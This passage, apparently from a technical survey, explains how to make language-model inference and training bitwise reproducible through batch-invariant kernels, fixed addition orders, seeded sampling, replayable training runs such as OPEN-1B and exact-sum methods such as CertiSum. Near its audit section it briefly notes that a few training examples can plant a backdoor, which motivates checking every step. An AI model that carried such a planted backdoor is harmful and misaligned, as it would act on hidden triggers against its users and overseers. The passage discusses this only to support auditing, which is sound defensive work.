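chance that the answer changes somewhere: 1 - (1 - p)ᴸ

With ρ = 0.1 and Δ = 0.063, p is about 0.3%, and 96% of 1,000-token answers would change somewhere. Using 32-bit arithmetic reduces Δ to about 0.00002 and the share of changed answers to 0.1%. Measurements fit these estimates fairly well. Across GPU types, between 31% and 100% of answers differed with 16-bit arithmetic, depending on the model and benchmark, and at most 0.5% differed with 32-bit arithmetic. The number of changed tokens falls only in proportion to the rounding error, so extra precision makes changes rarer but never rules them out.

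When a model's wording changes between runs, its final answer often stays the same. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, gave a model 1,319 school mathematics problems under three levels of server load. The wording changed on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33. A test that compares final answers will therefore miss most failures to repeat a run exactly.

### Batch-invariant kernels

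A batch-invariant kernel has to add up the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. In a standard language model, the operations that involve such sums are normalization, matrix multiplication and attention.

The usual form of normalization, RMSNorm, keeps the numbers in a token's array at a steady scale by dividing each one by the array's root mean square:

yᵢ = wᵢxᵢ / √((x₁² + … + xₙ²) / n)

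Here wᵢ is a learned weight. A fast kernel assigns each token's array to one core, but when there are fewer arrays than cores, it may split each sum of squares among several cores. The batch-invariant version never splits the sum, so some cores are idle when there are too few arrays. This matters little because small batches run quickly.

A matrix-multiplication kernel divides the output into rectangular tiles, and normally one core computes every sum in a tile from start to finish. A 1,024 × 1,024 output has only 64 tiles of 128 × 128, while an H100 GPU has up to 132 cores. To use the idle cores, standard libraries split each sum among several cores. For small batches, they may also switch to a different tensor-core instruction. Either choice can change the bits of the result, so Thinking Machines Lab compiled one configuration and used it for every batch size, which was about 20% slower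 than Nvidia's own library.

Attention, which lets a model use earlier tokens when it processes the current one, is harder to make repeatable. Servers save two arrays for each earlier token, its key and its value, in the KV cache. An attention kernel sums over all these tokens, so its result can also depend on how the server has split the text. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, with 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. The two groups take three blocks and two blocks if the kernel handles them separately, but exactly four blocks in total if it handles them together, so the additions are grouped differently. The solution is to write the new keys and values into the cache first, so that the kernel always works through one continuous sequence.

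While a model generates an answer one token at a time, the kernel usually has to split a long cache among cores. Standard kernels divide it into however many equal pieces will keep the chip busy, so 1,000 tokens might become four pieces of 250. The number of pieces can change with the batch. A batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of the pieces instead, so 1,000 tokens always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

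When the server splits a prompt, it also has to cut at the boundaries of these pieces. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the example of a server that reads 8,192 tokens at a time and receives two prompts of 6,000 tokens. By default it would read the first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second, so the length of one user's prompt would determine where the server cut another's. LMSYS, which develops the serving software SGLang, moved all such cuts to multiples of the piece size.

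### What batch invariance costs

In the first test by Thinking Machines Lab, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the standard kernels and 42 seconds with the improved batch-invariant ones, an increase of 62%. LMSYS reduced the average slowdown to 34% within weeks. In serving systems built on this approach, a single request that needs exact repetition can still force the whole batch onto the slower kernels. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that this cut a server's output by 56%. Its own system generates tokens with the fast kernels. Only for requests that need exact repetition, it then recomputes the tokens in a fixed way and discards any that don't match.

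Xin and colleagues found much larger slowdowns under realistic traffic. The deterministic modes built into SGLang and vLLM, another widely used serving program, took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per output token as the standard modes. The worst cases came from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing, so they overstate the slowdown at moderate load.

Their own system, Detent, relies on the observation that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant. Outputs come to depend on the batch when the software uses the number of tokens in it to choose kernels or set their options. Detent finds the few values that carry the token count into these choices and fixes them in advance to suit the expected traffic. It took only 4–17% longer per token than the standard modes. If the traffic changes and nobody retunes the system, it can become about four times slower.

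Another approach keeps the standard kernels and always gives them a batch of the same shape, padded with dummy entries if necessary. The kernels then need only a weaker property, which *CoRun* (2026) calls position invariance: at a fixed batch shape, a request's result must not depend on its place in the batch or on the other requests. *BlockLock* (2026) measured a slowdown of 5.4–6.9% for a method of this kind, in batches of four. The tests used different models, chips and loads, so they can't reliably rank the methods, but they suggest that exact repetition on one fixed system no longer has to involve a large slowdown.

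Switching on a deterministic mode doesn't guarantee exact repetition. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the built-in deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang with two models. vLLM's mode passed every comparison with Llama 3.1-8B, but with Gemma 3-4B, all four configurations of the two programs failed in every category. In both of vLLM's configurations, changing how the server split the prompt altered the bits in all 90 comparisons.

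Qin and colleagues also built their own inference engine, Vosti, with a machine-checked proof that scheduling and caching can't change the bits of a request's output. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, though it ran slower than SGLang's deterministic mode. The proof assumes the compiler is correct, and it shows only that outputs repeat, not that they are correct.

### Recording the conditions instead

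Cankaya left the kernels alone and asked what a second party would have to know to reproduce their output. The tests used unmodified inference software on rented Nvidia GPUs, mostly with prompts of about 10,000 tokens. Apart from the kernels with atomic adds, repeated runs gave identical bits once five conditions were the same:

1. the model of chip, which determines the arithmetic of its tensor cores and of its circuits for functions such as exponentials;
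2. the exact weights, in the number format that the server uses;
3. the parallelism layout, both for reading the prompt and for generating the answer;
4. the versions of all the software, including any custom kernels;
5. the batch size at each forward pass.

Only the batch size changes while a server is running, and recording it takes one whole number per pass. The content of the other requests never affected the result. The individual card didn't affect it either, since A100s from two rental companies gave the same bits. Updating CUDA, Nvidia's programming toolkit, from version 11.8 to 12.1 changed a model's internal arrays by 1–5%, but updating from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on the A100.

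The fifth condition needs a broad reading. Cankaya notes that if a server processes one prompt while generating answers to others, the log must also record each request's stage and length. It should probably also record how the server split each prompt and how much of it came from the cache. When Qin and colleagues tested Llama 3.1-8B in vLLM's ordinary mode, changing how prompts were split altered the bits in 41 of 90 comparisons, and reusing cached text altered them in 11 of 14.

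A person with this record can rerun the computation on the same model of chip. Someone without that chip can use Cankaya's emulator, a program that predicts the GPU's bits on ordinary processors. It combines the published models of tensor-core arithmetic with other results from reverse engineering. For instance, the GPU's circuits for exponentials and square roots can miss the correctly rounded answer by up to two units in the last place, so Cankaya fed them every possible input and saved the outputs in tables. Another table lists which kernel Nvidia's library uses for each matrix shape, because the choices follow no obvious pattern. The emulator also makes the same changes as the compiler, such as replacing a division with a multiplication by the reciprocal.

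The emulator matched all 71 million numbers recorded at several stages inside one attention block of the model Qwen3-4B, run on an A100 with a 4,000-token prompt. It also reproduced the model's other main type of block on four kinds of GPU, and a run through all 36 layers on the A100. It failed on an H100 with a 100-token prompt, where Nvidia's library switched to a proprietary kernel and 38% of the numbers in one matrix product differed.

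The emulator covers only inference on Nvidia chips. Training adds a backward pass, in which atomic adds are more common. The emulator also doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models, which include most of the largest current models. Several of these, including Qwen3-30B-A3B and GLM-4.6, repeated exactly on real GPUs. Cankaya inspected the code of one and concluded that emulating it would require no new kinds of arithmetic, but did not build the extension.

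Exact matching can expose details that an approximate comparison would miss. When Cankaya replayed A100 runs on an H100, a wrong batch size produced hardly more discrepancy than the change of chip alone. On the same model of chip, or in an emulator that matches it bit for bit, a wrong batch size shows up whenever it changes the order in which numbers are added.

### Splitting the model among a different number of chips

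Batch-invariant kernels don't make a model repeatable when it moves from two GPUs to four. Servers often use tensor parallelism, which divides each weight matrix among several chips. In some layers, each chip computes complete elements of the output, and the number of chips makes no difference. In others, each of *C* chips computes part of every sum, and the chips then add their results:

XW = X₁W₁ + X₂W₂ + … + X_C W_C

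With eight partial products, a single chip might add them from left to right. Two chips would add four each and then combine the two totals, which groups the same numbers differently. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, solved this with Tree-Based Invariant Kernels (TBIK). These add the products in a balanced tree:

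((p₁ + p₂) + (p₃ + p₄)) + ((p₅ + p₆) + (p₇ + p₈))

One chip can compute the whole tree, two can take half each, and four can take one pair each. The grouping stays the same because each chip always computes whole branches.

The team ran four models on up to eight GPUs, with batches of 8, 16 and 32. For Qwen3-8B, the twelve combinations produced an average of 12 different texts per competition mathematics problem with standard kernels, and about 8 with batch-invariant kernels alone. With TBIK added, they produced one text in every case, and the five highest token probabilities at each position also matched bit for bit. The result applies to the entire forward pass, but TBIK doesn't remove differences in arithmetic between types of chip. In the speed tests, exact repetition took 22–63% longer than ordinary inference.

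Zhang and colleagues developed TBIK for reinforcement learning, where one program generates answers and another uses them to adjust the weights, often with a different number of chips per copy of the model. If the two programs calculate different probabilities for the same answer, training can become unstable. TBIK made the probabilities identical. In one of Xin and colleagues' experiments, training collapsed when the probabilities differed and stayed stable when they matched bit for bit. AI companies therefore have their own reasons to pay for exact repetition.

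### Moving to another generation of chip

Changing the chip changes both the tensor-core arithmetic and the kernels. Cooper and colleagues avoid both changes with ReproFuse, a set of kernels for a model's linear layers, which multiply by matrices of learned weights and account for most of its computation. ReproFuse loads 16-bit weights, converts them to 32 bits, and multiplies them using ordinary fused multiply-add instructions rather than tensor cores. The IEEE 754 standard specifies the exact results of these instructions. The order of addition depends only on the size of the matrices.

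The kernels also skip autotuning, in which software times several configurations on the local chip and keeps the fastest. When the team ran the same search on three kinds of GPU, the selected configuration matched across all three for only three of nine matrix shapes. Repeating the search on a single GPU changed the selection for one of the nine.

Three Nvidia GPUs with different architectures, the A100, L40S and H100, produced bit-identical linear-layer outputs in all seven test cases. The complete run was not bit-identical because attention, normalization and the software that picks the next token still used ordinary kernels. The text still matched across all three GPUs in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In the twelfth, one problem out of more than 1,300 differed because a discrepancy of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in the first attention layer on the H100 eventually broke an exact tie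 between two tokens.

ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as the best earlier method for producing the same text on different chips. That method also used 32-bit arithmetic but left the order of addition to Nvidia's library. For the whole model to agree exactly, the attention kernel would also need a fixed order of addition.

### Random draws, tools and live data

Most chatbots run at a temperature above zero, which means they turn the scores into probabilities and draw the next token at random. A replay therefore also needs the same sampling settings and random numbers. Even with those fixed, the output can differ if the probabilities change. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found that batching noticeably changes probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, on both Huawei and Nvidia chips, and has much less effect on probabilities near 0 or 1.

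A server that takes all its random numbers from one stream has another problem, because each request's draws then depend on the other requests. LMSYS gives every request its own seed and adds noise computed from that seed to each token's score. The token with the highest total wins:

chosen token = the *i* with the largest sᵢ/T + gᵢ, where gᵢ = -ln(-ln uᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the token's score, T is the temperature, and uᵢ is a number between 0 and 1 computed from the seed. With this kind of noise, each token's chance of being selected is exactly the probability the model assigned to it. The same seed and scores always give the same token.

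Seeded sampling can still fail to repeat an output if one other request in the batch uses a different sampling method. Xin and colleagues tested SGLang's version in 20 such cases, and the output changed in all 20. It repeated correctly when every request used the same method. Their own system allows only one sampling method, and all 512 sampled answers replayed bit for bit in different batches.

Saving the tokens the model chose is enough to recompute what happened inside it, because the replay feeds them back in one by one instead of sampling new ones. Checking that the recorded tokens came from the stated random procedure also requires the seed.

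If the model used a tool, a replay should feed in the saved result instead of calling the tool again, because web pages and files may have changed since. This also avoids sending an email or deleting a file twice. The record needs the exact text that reached the model, including error messages and reflecting any cuts the software made, and the point at which it arrived. If several tools ran at once, the record also needs the order of their results. When several models work together, each one's messages are inputs to the others, so saving the messages lets a researcher replay each model separately.

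Live data can also enter without anyone calling a tool. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. Tests that ran past midnight therefore gave the model different prompts, and this, not the hardware, caused the differences of up to 37.6% that the team at first saw between GPUs. The safest record is the complete list of tokens the model received at each call, after the software has filled in dates, user profiles, hidden instructions and retrieved documents. At 4 bytes per token, a 100,000-token input takes only 400 kilobytes.

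### Checking a claim of exact repeatability

Anyone claiming exact repeatability should name the model, the chips and the software, list which changes leave the bits the same, and state what they compared. A strict test compares the bits of all the scores, because different scores can produce the same text. With ReproFuse, the A100 and the H100 produced the same text almost every time, but the gap between the top two candidates' scores was bit-identical at only 9.6% of positions.

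Changing one condition at a time helps to locate a failure:

| Test | Sign of failure | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat one request alone on the same machine | The bits differ although nothing has changed | Atomic adds or another race between threads |
| Run the request alone, then alongside 1 to 32 others | The bits change with the server's load | Batch-dependent kernels or kernel selection |
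| Run it with an empty cache, then with part of the prompt already cached | The first run differs from later ones | Attention sums that depend on how the server cuts up the text |
| Feed a finished answer back in as part of the prompt | The scores differ from those saved during generation | Different kernels for reading and generating |
| Change the number of GPUs | Each layout agrees only with itself | A different order of addition across chips |
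| Move to another model of chip | Each model of chip agrees only with itself | Different tensor-core arithmetic or kernels |
| Update the software | Mismatches begin with the update | New kernels or new rules for choosing them |
| Sample with a fixed seed while other requests use different settings | Temperature zero repeats, but random sampling doesn't | Shared random numbers or a change of sampling routine |
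| Compare the token lists that the model received | The lists differ, for example after midnight or a tool call | Live data missing from the record |
| Run the request on several machines of the same type | One machine disagrees with the rest | A faulty chip or a different software version |

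## Replaying a training run spread over many machines

Training a large model keeps hundreds or thousands of chips busy for weeks, whereas a finished model can answer a prompt in seconds on a handful. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so one changed bit can affect everything that follows. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, measured the effect on an 8-billion-parameter model trained with 4-bit numbers. After 40 steps on one GPU, they moved the run to four, and by step 41 its loss no longer matched that of a run that had stayed on one. They kept changing the parallelism layout, and the difference reached 4.2% within 200 steps.

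Replaying a training run requires the same fixed kernels and exact software versions as replaying a single answer. It also requires reproducing how the chips added up their results, which text went into which step, and what happened when a machine failed.

### Adding up gradients across chips

At each step, training computes a gradient, a list of numbers, one per weight, each showing how a small change in that weight would affect the error. In data parallelism, a common way to spread the work, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and compute a gradient from their own share of the batch. The groups must then add their gradients together before the weights are updated.

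This addition happens on several levels. A chip usually processes its share in smaller pieces, called micro-batches, and adds up their gradients. The chips within a machine then combine their totals, and the machines combine theirs. NCCL, Nvidia's library for such exchanges, chooses the order of addition based on the size of the message, the number of GPUs and the wiring of the network. Repeating the same training run on a differently wired cluster can therefore produce different weights.

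The simplest remedy is to fix the method in advance instead of letting the library choose it. vLLM's *Reproducibility*, a guide to repeating experiments bit for bit, restricts NCCL to its "ring" method, in which partial sums travel from chip to chip in a circle. This helps only while the number and arrangement of the chips stay the same.

A more reliable remedy is to send all the numbers before adding them. Each chip is assigned one part of the gradient, and the others send it their versions of that part. Sending involves no arithmetic, so it can't change any bits. The assigned chip then adds the versions in a fixed order. Donaghy and colleagues built this exchange for OPEN-1B because a single chip could match NCCL's sums only to about one part in 10¹¹. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek describes a similar exchange, used mainly to limit rounding errors, in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its report on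 models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters.

### Atomic additions in the backward pass

The backward pass of attention usually relies on atomic adds. A fast kernel gives each processor core one block of keys and values. The core goes through all the queries, the arrays that tokens use to look up earlier tokens, and computes its contribution to each query's gradient. Many cores therefore add to each query's gradient, by default in whatever order they finish.

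FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention kernel, has a deterministic mode in which the cores take turns adding their results. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that this can cut the throughput of the backward pass by up to 37.9%. The paper attributes the loss to poor scheduling, in which all the cores start with the same block of queries, finish it at about the same time, and then have to queue.

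Their solution is to stagger the work. With four cores and four blocks of queries, the cores process the blocks in these orders:

| Core | Order of blocks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 0, 1 |
| 3 | 3, 0, 1, 2 |

At any moment each core is adding to a different block, so no core has to wait. The order of additions to each block is still fixed. For example, block 0 always receives contributions from cores 0, 3, 2 and 1, in that order.

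Language models usually need a further adjustment, because a token may look only at tokens before it. Keys near the start of a text then matter to many queries and keys near the end to few, so some cores have much more work than others. DASH pairs the longest jobs with the shortest. Let *c* be the time a core needs to compute one block and *r* the time to add the result. For *m* attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation) on *n* cores, the team's scheduling model gives:

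FlashAttention-3's deterministic schedule: about m·n·(c + r)

DASH's schedule: m·(n + 1)·(c + r) / 2

This would nearly halve the time, but on Nvidia's H800 GPUs the measured speed-up of the backward pass was at most 1.28-fold. Qiang and colleagues built the model to find better schedules, not to predict running times, and it leaves out much of what happens on a real chip.

DeepSeek removes the atomic adds another way, by giving each core a separate buffer and then adding up the buffers in a fixed order. OPEN-1B instead converts the contributions to 64-bit fixed-point numbers, which add exactly, like whole numbers, so their order no longer matters.

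Mixture-of-experts models have another problem in the backward pass. Chips send data to whichever chip holds the relevant sub-network, and several senders may write into the same buffer. If each sender's position in the buffer depends on when its data arrives, so does the order of the later sum. DeepSeek's software determines the order of the tokens in advance and gives each sender its own part of the buffer.

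### Data order, restarts and changes of cluster size

Training software commonly divides the dataset among workers, which are processes that each feed data to one chip, and each worker shuffles its own share. Changing the number of workers therefore changes the batches, even with the same random seed.

OPEN-1B puts all the text into one canonical order before dividing it. A random-number generator decides which source, such as web pages or code, supplies the next document. Other generators shuffle the files within each source and the documents within each file. The software joins the documents into one long sequence and cuts it into windows of 4,097 tokens. The model takes the first 4,096 as input, and the extra token is the target for its last prediction. The result depends only on the seed and the list of files. Python's built-in hash function can give a different number each time a program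 starts, so Donaghy and colleagues used the standard function SHA-256 to turn each source's name into a seed.

The workers then take windows in rotation:

worker *r* of *R* processes window *m* if *m* divided by *R* leaves remainder *r*

With 48 workers, worker 5 takes windows 5, 53, 101 and so on. Adding machines changes which worker processes a window but not which windows belong to a training step, as long as the work still divides evenly.

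Long runs rarely finish without interruption. A restart needs a checkpoint, the state of every random-number generator and the exact position in the data. OPEN-1B's record of that position includes the number of documents taken from each source and any tokens left over in a partly filled window. Restarts split the run into seven segments. Each restart began from the latest checkpoint and repeated some steps of the previous segment, so the team could test it by comparing hashes.

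The record should also include interventions during training. In OPEN-1B's run, an automatic rule skipped five weight updates whenever the gradient became unusually large, which happened twice, at steps 1,782 and 43,737. A replay that includes the rule will skip the same updates, but any such decisions that engineers make by hand have to be written down.

Changing the size of the cluster is harder to handle because it regroups the gradient sum. In the main part of OPEN-1B's run, each step had 288 micro-batches, so each of the 48 GPUs added up the gradients from six of them before exchanging anything. On 24 GPUs, each would have added up the gradients from twelve. The canonical data order doesn't prevent this regrouping. Either the trace must record the layout used at every step, so that a replay can use the same one, or the training run must use a method of addition that gives the same result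 however the numbers are grouped. Donaghy and colleagues claim that replay doesn't depend on the number of devices, but Rhyner and colleagues point out that Donaghy's team reports no replay with a different number.

### Reinforcement learning with separate engines

After learning to predict text, most chatbots go through reinforcement learning. The model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Generation and training usually run in separate programs, called engines, which can compute different probabilities for the same token.

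This affects the result because, as Yang and colleagues explain, the training rule weighs each token by a ratio:

ratio = probability computed by the training engine / probability computed by the generating engine

Before the first weight update, the generating engine and the training engine have the same weights, so the ratio of the training engine's probability for a token to the generating engine's should be exactly 1. If the generating engine computes 0.50 and the training engine computes 0.52, the ratio is 1.04, and training proceeds as if the model had already changed.

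The remedy is to make both engines produce the same bits, generally with batch-invariant kernels. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* demonstrates this for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, with vLLM generating the answers and the TorchTitan library training the model. Hatta cites a similar combination of SGLang and the training software slime, which made the whole reinforcement-learning process reproducible. vLLM's guide pairs its batch-invariant mode with the deterministic mode of Megatron-LM, Nvidia's software for training large models, in an example with only half a billion parameters. This setup also requires removing FlashAttention-3 and changing several settings.

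A replay doesn't need matching engines if the record contains the generated tokens, the probabilities the generating engine assigned to them, and the scores. An auditor can treat these as input data and recompute only the training. Checking that the stated weights generated those answers is a separate task, and it also requires knowing which version of the weights produced each answer, since generation often continues while training updates the model.

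### How OPEN-1B makes each step replayable

The most complete public example is OPEN-1B, a language model that the company Gensyn released in September 2026. It has 1.61 billion parameters, and Gensyn trained it on 400 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific text. The run used 48 H100 GPUs in six machines and lasted 29.5 days, 27.8 of them in active training. Gensyn published the data, the training code, the checkpoints and a program that lets outsiders recompute any step on a single device, which can be an Nvidia GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor.

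All of these devices have to produce the same bits, so every operation in the model goes through RepOps, Gensyn's library of reproducible operations. RepOps fixes the order of additions in every sum and the conventions for rounding and very small numbers. The initial weights come from the library's counter-based generator, which gives every device the same random numbers. The model doesn't use dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the only other random draws are those that set the data order.

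During the original run, the cluster computed a hash after every step, covering the data, the gradient, the weights and the optimizer's state. It saved a full checkpoint every 100 steps. A replay of one step then works as follows:

1. The auditor loads the nearest earlier checkpoint and recomputes any steps in between.
2. The software reconstructs the step's 1,152 windows of text and assigns them to 48 virtual GPUs in the same way as the cluster.
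3. The auditor's device does the work of each virtual GPU in turn. For each one, it computes and adds up the gradients of six micro-batches of four windows.
4. It adds the totals of the eight virtual GPUs in each machine in ascending order.
5. It combines the totals *g* of the six machines in the same pairs as the cluster: ((g₁ + g₂) + (g₃ + g₄)) + (g₅ + g₆).
6. It applies the optimizer, computes a hash of the new state and compares it with the published one.

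To save memory, the device keeps only one running total for the eight GPUs of a machine. It combines each pair of machines' totals as soon as both are complete, so it has to keep only a few at a time, and it can move those not in use to disk. Chips differ in how they carry out division, so both the cluster and the replay compute averages by multiplying by a precomputed reciprocal.

Exact repetition also helped the team explain a failure. In an early attempt, the gradient in the first part of the network grew out of control after about 2,000 steps. The team changed possible causes one at a time, including the attention kernel, the order of addition, the data order and the learning rate. The problem disappeared only when they removed the 8-bit rounding of the weights. Training had been adjusting the rounding's step size, the distance between neighbouring values, and it had drifted until most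 of the weights' detail was lost. The team fixed this by recomputing the step size from the weights at every training step. A standard alternative, rounding up or down at random, would have required another reproducible source of random numbers.

A matching hash shows that a training step used the declared data and recipe. It doesn't show that the data were harmless, though an auditor can inspect them. A mismatch could come from undisclosed data, an undocumented change to the recipe or silent data corruption in the original run.

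All the paper's authors work at Gensyn, which has a commercial interest in these results. The paper calls the RepOps library "proprietary", so auditors check Gensyn's claim with its own software. An independent implementation of the same rules would be a stronger test.

### What reproducibility costs, and who can afford the audit

OPEN-1B trained 5.2 to 6.8 times more slowly than the same architecture in ordinary PyTorch, the most widely used software for neural networks. This comparison understates the slowdown because the reproducible version used fast 8-bit integer arithmetic for most matrix multiplications, while PyTorch used 16-bit numbers. When both used 16-bit numbers, the reproducible version was 12.2 times slower on one machine.

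These figures exclude hashing, which took about 6 seconds per step, or 21% of the running time on six machines. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove nearly all of that by computing the hashes on the GPUs. The deterministic exchange between machines also gets slower relative to NCCL's as the cluster grows. It took 1.13 times as long on two machines and 3.54 times as long on six, partly because six is not a power of two, so the pairing needs extra steps.

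The slower training limited how much text the model could learn from. OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size trained on ten times as many tokens.

The burden on auditors follows from the paper's figures. This is arithmetic, not a measurement:

- **Number of steps:** 400 billion tokens at 4.72 million per step make about 85,000 steps. The run actually took 80,957, because the batches were smaller at the start and twice as large for the last tenth of the tokens.
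- **Speed of one GPU:** Eight H100s processed 42,100 tokens a second, so one would process about 5,260.
- **One step:** 4.72 million tokens at that speed take one H100 about 15 minutes.
- **The whole run:** 400 billion tokens take about 76 million seconds, or 2.4 years.

The calculation assumes that a single GPU works as fast as one-eighth of an eight-GPU machine, and it leaves out the time spent on hashing and disk access. Most volunteers would have slower hardware than an H100.

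Checkpoints are 100 steps apart, so the work divides naturally into stretches of 100 steps. One H100 would take about 25 hours to replay most stretches, and twice as long for those near the end. The run contains about 810 stretches, so 810 people with one H100 each could check most of it in about a day. Each checkpoint takes up roughly 16 gigabytes, because every weight needs 2 bytes for itself and 8 for the optimizer's two running averages. All the checkpoints together take up 13 terabytes.

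Donaghy and colleagues propose this kind of collective audit, but they don't report how many steps outsiders have verified. Checking a random sample of steps would take less work but leave the rest unchecked. Those unchecked steps could matter, because the team cites evidence that a few training examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

Earlier methods for auditing training had to tolerate small differences. Proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, has the trainer save checkpoints and the order of the data. A verifier then recomputes parts of the run and accepts results that are close enough, so a dishonest trainer might hide a small change within that tolerance. In 2024, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh had the trainer compute at higher precision and record how it rounded, so that an auditor with a different GPU could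 reproduce the training exactly. OPEN-1B needs no such record because it makes every device round the same way.

### CertiSum: making the order irrelevant

Fixing the order of addition is not always enough. Rhyner and colleagues note that two chips can follow the same order and still produce different results, because chipmakers round the intermediate results of low-precision multiplications differently. Their system, CertiSum, published in November 2026, instead ensures that sums are not rounded until the end. When every addition is exact, the total is the same in any order, as it is for whole numbers.

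CertiSum works with MXFP4, a 4-bit format in which each element can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. Each block of 32 elements shares a scale, a power of two that multiplies them all. Chips add the products of these numbers in 32-bit floating point, which can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million.

To compute one element of a matrix product, a chip multiplies two rows of *K* numbers term by term and adds up the results. CertiSum expresses each row in units of half its smallest scale, which turns all the elements into whole numbers aₖ and bₖ. The sum is exact in every order if

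|a₁b₁| + |a₂b₂| + … + |a_K b_K| < 2²⁴

No partial sum can be larger in size than this total, whichever terms it contains. Every intermediate result therefore fits into 32-bit floating point without rounding. (CertiSum also checks that the unit itself is neither too large nor too small for the format.)

If all the blocks have the same scale, the largest element, 6, becomes 12, so no product exceeds 144. A sum of 4,096 products then stays below 590,000, far under the limit. If most blocks in both rows have scales eight times the smallest, products can be 64 times as large. The sum could then reach almost 38 million and is no longer certain to be exact.

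Adding up all the absolute products would take about as much work as the original multiplication, so CertiSum starts with a cheaper test. While converting a row to 4 bits, it records the sum of the absolute values *L*, the largest absolute value *M* and the sum of the squares *Q*. The total can't exceed the smallest of these three numbers:

L_a·M_b, M_a·L_b and √(Q_a·Q_b)

If the smallest bound is below 2²⁴, CertiSum accepts the chip's ordinary result. Otherwise it tries tighter bounds that take more computation, and if those fail, it recomputes the sum exactly with wider numbers. When the team trained on educational web text, 99.2% of the matrix outputs needed no more than 24 bits. The quick test rarely succeeds in attention and in most of the multiplications that compute weight gradients, so CertiSum sends those operations straight to slower, exact kernels. These operations account for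 46–68% of the arithmetic in matrix multiplications.

Exact addition also keeps the result the same when the number of chips changes, because each chip keeps its partial sum unrounded until the chips have combined them all. Dividing the matrix differently doesn't change any scale either, because the blocks of 32 are set by position in the whole matrix.

Rhyner and colleagues used CertiSum to train Qwen3-8B-Base for 200 steps on AMD's MI350X and Nvidia's GB200, with one GPU and with four. The loss matched bit for bit at every step, and so did the final weights and optimizer states. With the manufacturers' own software, the two chips' results differed from the start, by a median of 0.75% on web text and 1.19% on code. In another test, on AMD GPUs only, the team changed the layout every 40 steps, and the CertiSum run still matched a run on a single GPU.

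With larger inputs, the exact sums added 11.8–60.5% to the time per step, compared with a version of the same software that didn't guarantee exactness. With smaller inputs, the increase was as high as 77.3%. But 4-bit arithmetic is so fast that CertiSum still matched or beat the speed of ordinary 16-bit training on the larger inputs. The slowdown also depends on the text. Switching from web pages to code lengthened CertiSum's steps by 16–22%, mostly because more sums needed exact treatment, while the other versions hardly slowed down.

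These tests were far smaller than a full training run. At 4,096 tokens per step, the comparison between AMD and Nvidia covered about 820,000 tokens, whereas OPEN-1B trained on 400 billion. CertiSum has not yet been shown to work on a large cluster, but its arguments about exactness don't depend on the length of the run. It could be adapted to 8-bit floating-point numbers but would be less efficient, because their sums more often need extra bits.

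### Deterministic training at frontier scale

AI companies have their own reasons to make training deterministic. When a bug or faulty chip corrupts a run, the damage may not show until much later. Engineers often look for the cause by comparing the run's loss and gradient size with those of another run, but Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *OpGuard* that these signals are too noisy to locate it. The team, from the University of Michigan and ByteDance, bases its debugging method on bitwise comparison. Qiang and colleagues, some of whom also work at ByteDance, describe deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry.

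The usual tools offer much weaker guarantees than OPEN-1B. AMD's guide *Determinism and reproducibility* distinguishes runs that only use a fixed seed from runs that are deterministic bit for bit. PyTorch's deterministic mode reports an error if an operation has no deterministic version, and its guarantee covers only one release on one platform, according to Yang and colleagues. Megatron Core, the main library in Nvidia's Megatron software, also has a deterministic mode. Rhyner and colleagues give its overhead as just 2%, but it guarantees bit-identical results only if the layout and hardware stay the same.

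DeepSeek makes the strongest claim for a very large model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which it uses 49 billion for each token, and the company trained it on 33 trillion tokens. DeepSeek claims that its kernels are deterministic and batch-invariant from end to end, so that training and inference agree bit for bit. It replaced Nvidia's matrix library with its own and in most cases stopped splitting long sums among cores. Where it still splits a sum, it saves the parts separately and adds them in a fixed order.

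DeepSeek uses two kernels to compute attention during generation. One computes a whole sequence on a single group of cores, which is efficient while there are enough sequences to keep the chip busy. The other spreads a sequence over several groups to finish the last few sequences sooner. Both add the numbers in the same order, so switching between them doesn't change the result.

DeepSeek describes the overhead as "minimal", but its claim covers only repetition within its own system, not on other types of chip. The training software also rounds some gradients up or down at random before sending them between chips, so a replay would have to reproduce those random draws.

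| System | Scale of the training | What can change without changing the bits | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core's deterministic mode | Production software for large models | Nothing except the time of the run | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V4's kernels | 1.6 trillion parameters, 33 trillion tokens | Other requests in the batch | "Minimal" |
| OPEN-1B | 1.61 billion parameters, 400 billion tokens | The type of chip, with the original layout imitated on one device | 5.2–6.8 times slower |
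| CertiSum | 8 billion parameters, 200 steps | The layout and the make of GPU | 11.8–60.5% at larger input sizes |

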